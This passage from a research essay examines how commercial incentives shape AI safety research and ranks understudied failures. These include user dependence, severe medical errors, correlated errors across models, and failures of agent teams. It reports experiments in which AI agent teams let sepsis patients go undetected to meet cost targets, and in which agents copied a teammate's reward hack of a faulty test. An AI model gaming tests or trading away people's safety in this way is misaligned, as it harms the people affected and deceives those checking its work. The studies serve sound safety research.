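Researchers outside the companies soon used the new records. *AVOID* (2023) combined them with other sources in a worldwide collection of incidents. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched 2,703 records for circumstances that tend to occur together. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared automated driving with human driving using only NHTSA's public files, so the study did not need any company's permission.

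The order did not require companies to report how far their cars had driven. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data without the mileage. A company may report more crashes than a rival only because its cars drove further. Similarly, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell.

Other gaps in the records make companies even harder to compare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that some companies learn more about their crashes than others, and that early reports may be incomplete or unverified. A company whose cars automatically send back crash data may look worse than one that relies on customers to report crashes. The records are therefore better for finding patterns to investigate than for deciding whose cars are safest.

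Outsiders' work on these records supports the view that a lack of data had held some research back. But the order also exposed companies to bad publicity, so it changed their incentives as well as outsiders' access to data. Driverless taxis were spreading at the same time and would have attracted researchers anyway. To test the order's effect, researchers would have to compare studies of crashes that companies had to report with studies of similar crashes that they did not have to report.

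An amendment to the crash-reporting rules that took effect in June 2025 may allow such a test. Companies previously had to report any crash after which a car was towed away, whether it involved automated driving or driver assistance. They must still do so for automated driving, but they now have to report a driver-assistance crash of this kind only if it also involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. If research on the less serious driver-assistance crashes now falls behind research on similar automated-driving crashes, the loss of data is a plausible cause. Comparing research on serious crashes, which companies must report for both technologies, would help to separate the amendment's effect from that of growing interest in driverless taxis.

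NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319, because of the amendment and their growing experience with the rules. It says it kept the kinds of report that had helped its investigators most. That may be right for finding defects, but researchers also need records of small failures to learn how often they lead to large ones.

The order also covers only crashes. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency's head told self-driving companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. If a driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching anything and the patient reaches hospital late, the incident would not appear in the crash data.

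### Public money for neglected failures

If funders decide what gets studied, public money for work on rare or hostile inputs should lead more researchers to study them. In 2019, DARPA started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which paid for defences against adversarial examples and for better ways to test them. By then, researchers had already proposed dozens of defences and broken many of them. The programme may have improved the work, but it can't have caused the original interest. Companies also took part, and Intel led one of the projects with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

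The UK AI Security Institute's grants are a more promising test because they cover subjects with fewer papers. In 2024 the institute offered up to £200,000 per project for research on how society can withstand harm from AI, such as deepfakes or failures in the financial system. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, initially a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Amazon and Anthropic were among the fund's backers, so it isn't fully independent of commercial money.

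A list of projects can't show what the grants changed, because some of the winners would have done similar work anyway. The institute could find out by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If the losers went back to raising benchmark scores while the winners spent years on neglected failures, the grants probably caused the difference. If both groups kept studying neglected failures, their convictions would be the better explanation.

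### What happens when researchers join companies?

Following researchers from universities into companies is a more direct way to look for commercial influence. The closest study so far is *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026). It links the papers and job histories of about 150,000 computer scientists, then compares those who joined one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track university jobs.

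Five years after the move, researchers who had joined companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group. Their output fell by 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers, relative to the same group. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 others go unpublished each year because researchers choose these companies over universities.

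Those totals are rough. Researchers who later joined companies had been publishing more, and increasing their AI output faster, before they moved. Some may have rushed out papers to attract an offer, in which case their output would have dropped somewhat anyway. But another study, using American census records, found a similar fall. Among 42,000 AI researchers, those who left universities for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out more than six times as many patents, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

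The effect on quality is less clear. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became relatively more likely to write a highly cited AI paper and less likely to write a highly cited paper in other areas. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The results may differ because the first study compares people at six very large companies with new university staff, while the second covers industry more widely.

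Miserocchi and colleagues also divided the papers by type of conference. Within AI, the fall was smallest in language processing. They suggest this may be because large companies have the computers and data the work needs. Outside AI, some of the largest falls were in security and robotics, and the team worries that fewer independent researchers will be left to check whether surgical robots and other machines are safe.

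These categories are too broad to show which failures the papers studied. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that companies' hiring reduces research on fairness and on the theory of how models work, but they leave that question for later.

### A study that could settle more

Researchers could extend this work from the number of papers to their content:

1. Find people who joined a company, and others with similar records who wanted to join but could not. A hiring freeze would help, because it turns away candidates for reasons unrelated to their research.
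2. Collect each person's papers from five years before the move, or planned move, to five years after it.
3. Have readers who don't know where the authors worked record which failure each paper studies, how rare it is, and who would be harmed.
4. Compare the change in the two groups.

Let A₀ and A₁ be the shares of papers on rare, costly failures before and after the move for people who joined, and B₀ and B₁ the shares for those who could not. The estimated effect of joining is:

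(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If the share fell from 20% to 8% among people who joined and from 20% to 17% among the others, the estimate would be −12 − (−3) = −9 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of any general loss of interest in the subject, as long as that loss would have affected both groups equally.

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the six companies over the next three years by about 2 to 6 percentage points, which is probably too small an effect for the comparison to be useful here. If acceptance raised the chance by 5 points, and joining cut the share of an author's papers on rare failures by 10 points, that share would differ between accepted and rejected authors by only half a point on average, which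 is hard to detect. Acceptance might also encourage authors to stay with the same topic, whoever employed them.

Even the stronger design would miss unpublished work inside companies, although patents, interviews and internal project records could reveal some of it.

The design would also miss influence that works by selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that a company can fund honest researchers whose research interests already suit it. Their careers then advance faster, and the field changes even though no one has changed topics.

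Research on social media may show commercial incentives shaping what gets studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the papers on the subject in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and most did not disclose them. Papers with such ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. The ties may have changed researchers' choices, or companies may have preferred people who already studied something else. Either would help a company whose design was causing harm.

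### Grading the four routes

Commercial incentives could influence researchers through benchmarks, visible product errors, money and jobs, or control over publication and data. The evidence for these routes varies a good deal.

The evidence that visible errors change what companies work on is moderately strong. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their software after a public audit, Uber changed its car's software after a death, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after users complained about a flattering chatbot. The evidence that visible errors change academic research is weaker. Papers on hallucination multiplied after ChatGPT's release, but so did papers on most other limitations of language models.

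Commercial incentives are a weak explanation for why benchmarks began reporting average scores and a moderate one for why they still do. Government funders and academics established the practice, and convenience would have kept much of it going even without those incentives. Companies now have the computers to win most of the rankings and the budgets to advertise their wins.

Money, computing power and jobs clearly reduce the amount of public research, since people who join companies publish far less. Universities' lack of computing power probably also limits which failures they can examine. It is plausible that working for a company, or hoping to, makes machine learning researchers turn away from rare or costly failures in particular, but nobody has shown this.

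There is strong evidence that control over data hinders outside research. Outsiders studied crash records once NHTSA made them public, but the lack of mileage figures limited what they could conclude. The evidence that companies suppress finished papers is only moderate, because it rests on a few disputes and the accounts of people involved.

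## Which safety-relevant failures remain understudied?

A failure is understudied if it causes, or could plausibly cause, serious harm, researchers have published little about it relative to that harm, and more research would help prevent it. A low paper count is evidence only of how much researchers have published, and it can be misleading even about that.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 papers that leading AI conferences accepted in 2025. It found ten on harm to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling, the loss of a skill through letting a machine do the work. The article also describes studies of deskilling among doctors, consultants and programmers, which the search missed because they appeared in a medical journal and elsewhere, not at those conferences.

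A few papers may be enough if a failure does little damage or people already know how to prevent it. Uber, for example, could have left Volvo's emergency braking switched on without any new research. Researchers can also publish a great deal on a topic without examining the main danger. Companies learned little about how real attackers work from thousands of papers on tiny changes to photographs.

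### Dependence and loss of skill

The evidence that chatbots slowly harm their users is suggestive but mostly weak. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who had got used to AI help with colonoscopies did worse without it. The study was observational, so another change at the clinics may explain the result. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI help did better on data-science tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved. Another study followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use it more.

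Rare effects need much larger studies. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT implies one or two such people in a group of 1,000. Suppose researchers wanted to test whether a daily time limit would halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people they would need in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

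Here p₁ is 0.0015, p₂ is 0.00075, and 7.85 comes from the two chosen levels of certainty. The study would need about 31,000 people per group. Few universities could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

Technical researchers have published very little on the subject. The ten papers make up about one in 200 of the safety papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard found for 2025. They searched for words such as "deskill" and "offload" and could not check thousands of results by hand, so they may have missed relevant work, such as a paper on whether students learn less with a chatbot. But Strauss and colleagues, using a different list of words, also found no papers on addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard also looked at documents that seven companies published about their models up to December 2025. The companies regularly discussed discrimination, illegal content and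 hacking, but discussed deskilling and addiction far less.

Research on young people is less scarce, but little of it tests a remedy. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18. CHI, a conference on how people use computers, published 71 of them, and the three security conferences in the search published one each. For most risks, researchers had proposed safeguards but had not built or tested them. Many of the tests they did run measured how well the software worked, not whether it protected anyone.

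Safeguards for young people who use AI can fail badly. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI. In another study, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and directed the user to help in only 10%.

Companies have little commercial reason to reduce users' dependence on chatbots, since they lose traffic when a chatbot persuades a lonely user to log off. Yet they already cut off people on free plans who use too much computing power, so they could also set limits to protect users' health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that the problem is also neglected because companies give priority to harms that existing laws cover, dependence is hard to spot in its early stages, and academics prefer problems on which they can publish quickly. They acknowledge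 that these explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions.

China's internet regulator announced provisional rules in 2026 that include time limits and reminders for users of humanlike chatbots, although their scope is unclear. If Chinese companies start to study emotional dependence and similar companies elsewhere do not, that would be good evidence that incentives had held the research back. The ImpactBench test of emotional dependence is also progress, but scoring a chatbot's replies can't show how months of use affect a person.

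### Dangerous errors in medical answers

Academics publish more on medicine than on most other high-risk uses of AI, but fewer researchers measure how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed don't separate mild harms from serious ones.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, first without help and then with different kinds of help. A radiologist marked each wrong option that could seriously harm a patient if a doctor acted on it. The researchers called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was one of these options and the model mostly stuck to it when they repeated the question.

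| Help given to the model | Correct | High-risk error | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Explanation by a clinician | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| One search of a radiology website | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Search and reasoning in several steps | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

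The models were more accurate when they searched in several steps than when they searched once, but they also made slightly more high-risk errors and noticeably more overconfident ones. A hospital that chose between the two methods by accuracy alone would therefore get more of both kinds of error.

However, the study's title overstates the divergence. The clinicians' explanations improved every measure, although no hospital could supply such explanations, because the clinicians already knew the answers when they wrote them. High-risk errors also made up 40% to 47% of all errors regardless of what help the models had, so models that made far fewer errors also made far fewer high-risk ones.

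When the models had no help, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those questions were 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. On one of them, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk answer.

If researchers could work out what such cases have in common, hospitals could send them straight to a specialist. Rejecting answers based on the models' confidence would let many dangerous ones through, because confidence averaged 88% on high-risk errors and 95% on correct answers.

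Hospitals have good reason to want this research, but the maker of a general-purpose model has less, because it may never hear about a patient harmed by a wrong answer. Wind and colleagues have made it easier for others to score severity, but written exam questions differ greatly from patient care, where a doctor can look at the scan and overrule the model. To learn how much harm these errors do, researchers would have to compare real consultations with the patients' later outcomes, as the Michigan team did for Epic's sepsis alerts.

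### Agents that work together

Silva and Oduro counted hardly any safety papers on how AI agents affect one another, but several detailed experiments on this appeared in the autumn of 2026.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide which target to miss.

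Teams of nine agents sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about five for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on another task.

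The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients and try to repair it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for those behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it:

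(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 0.84

This is good but not conclusive evidence. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them had access to the outcome of each run. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news recommender. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the coordinator write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

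Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Catching the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected work (34%) still cheated.

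Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents followed. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Cheating also mostly failed to carry over when a new agent took up the work from written notes. Copying is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in real use.

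Agents that serve different people have additional problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. When the agents shared a computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. As teams using Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

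The remedies often took little effort. In a simulated clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions. But each setting needed its own remedy, and a company would have to discover the problem before it could write the instructions.

Failures within a single team of agents are no longer as neglected as they were in 2025. Anthropic researchers took part in two of these three studies, although Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep ignoring the subject. Companies that sell teams of agents have a commercial interest in making them work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes 116 papers on agent security, 26 of which cover attacks involving several agents or their wider surroundings. That share may be too high because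 the survey used looser inclusion criteria for topics with few papers.

There is still little research on how agents from different companies interact. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls work on interactions between agents "largely exploratory", and the autumn experiments all used simulated tasks. Companies have little reason to fund this research when it is unclear which of them is to blame for a joint failure.

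### Failures that many systems share

Similar agents can also interfere with one another by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports on groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Groups using a Gemini model completed 5.04 jobs on average. When each agent received a different number in its instructions, the average rose to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number made little difference.

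Similarity is more dangerous when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Failures are correlated if two systems fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Suppose a hospital runs every scan through two programs, each of which misses 1% of tumours, and a doctor looks at any case on which they disagree. The hospital misses a tumour only when both programs do. The probability is:

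P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the failure rate of each program, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the programs always fail together.

| Correlation | Tumours that both programs miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Suppose a program and its backup each miss 1% of the cases they should catch. Out of a million such cases, the program alone would miss 10,000. If the two programs' failures are independent, the backup catches 99% of those, but if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only about half. The correlation could be close to 1 for two products built on the same language model, even if different companies sell them.

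Engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

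Taking a majority vote of three programs reduced failures, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed an average of 387 times in a million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. With independent failures, the probability of at least two of the three programs failing on the same input would have been about 3p², where p is 0.000387, which is less than one failure in a million inputs.

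*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among five programs on 224 programming problems. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

Voting among models can even be less accurate than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but other models often outvoted it.

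The medical models in Wind and colleagues' study also tended to make the same mistakes. Without help, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If three models with the study's average error rate failed independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would not always choose the same wrong option. A doctor who was reassured by the models' agreement would be misled in these cases.

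Buying the second system from another company is a weak safeguard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

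These comparisons depend on what researchers count as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard for all of them. A hospital cares how often both programs miss a tumour, whatever the reason. But the reason affects the remedy, since a different model won't help with a case that is hard for every model.

Researchers have measured the correlations between models' errors well, but on exams, forecasts and programming problems, so the results don't show how many people shared failures have hurt. Companies also have little incentive to make their models fail differently, because they lose customers when their model is worse than a rival's, but not when both are wrong about the same things. Recent theory is moving from describing shared errors to limiting them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how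 far training can reduce the errors that accurate models share. According to the paper, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but standard training often doesn't produce this variety.

### Rare diseases, small languages and overlooked groups

Language models learn common facts better than rare ones. Each passage of training text pushes the model towards predicting similar text, so the total push towards a fact is roughly proportional to how often it appears. A disease that appears once in ten million sentences gets a thousandth of the push of one that appears once in ten thousand, and later training can easily overwrite what the model learned about the rarer disease.

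A model may also encode a rare fact but never output it. Many systems choose each word only from the most likely candidates, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. If a model gives several common diseases a combined probability of 91% and the correct, rare disease 4%, it will never name the rare one, even if a doctor asks repeatedly.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which openly available models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the patient's symptoms. It also cites findings that models were more likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training data, and that they failed at reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they could solve in standard English. Such failures barely affect an average score when the disease or group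 is rare.

Many of these results come from older models, and the 90.5% score on Colombian law suggests that newer ones can do well on at least some national subjects. The subject is also less neglected than a search of any one field would suggest. Badhe and colleagues, who work at Google, draw on more than 120 works, which they found scattered across machine learning, language processing and ethics, with different terms and tests.

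Commercial incentives probably matter most for small and poor groups, because improving a model for them brings in little money. The remedies also have drawbacks. A model can look up rare facts in documents, but search tools tend to favour popular ones. Training more heavily on rare text can expose private information, because models are most likely to repeat rare examples word for word. Reporting results separately by language, dialect and group would be easier, but the main leaderboards rarely do this.

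### How strong is the case for each?

The table ranks the five by the strength of the evidence that they are understudied.

| Rank | Failure | Evidence of harm | Published research | Most useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence and loss of skill | Moderate, but cause is hard to prove | Very little at technical conferences | Long trials of safeguards |
| 2 | Dangerous medical errors | Strong on exams, weak for patients | Much on accuracy, less on severity | Follow-up of real patients |
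| 3 | Failures among agents | Strong in simulations | Little until 2025, now growing | Tests across companies |
| 4 | Failures that systems share | Strong for shared errors, weak for harm | Moderate, and decades old | Tests on systems in use |
| 5 | Rare knowledge, languages and groups | Strong, but often from older models | Substantial but scattered | Separate scores for each group |

Dependence ranks first because so few technical researchers are trying to measure or prevent its harms, although those harms are harder to prove. Shared failures are the best measured and would rank first on that basis alone, but they rank lower because many people already study them and the damage in real use is uncertain.

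Reward hacking by a single model is no longer understudied. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) presented it as an open research problem. Vaid now describes a large body of work on it, and both Anthropic and Google have published research on it in their own models. Companies have a clear commercial reason to fund this work, because customers soon notice code that passes its tests but doesn't do its job. A shortage of research is no longer a good explanation for why models still hack their rewards.
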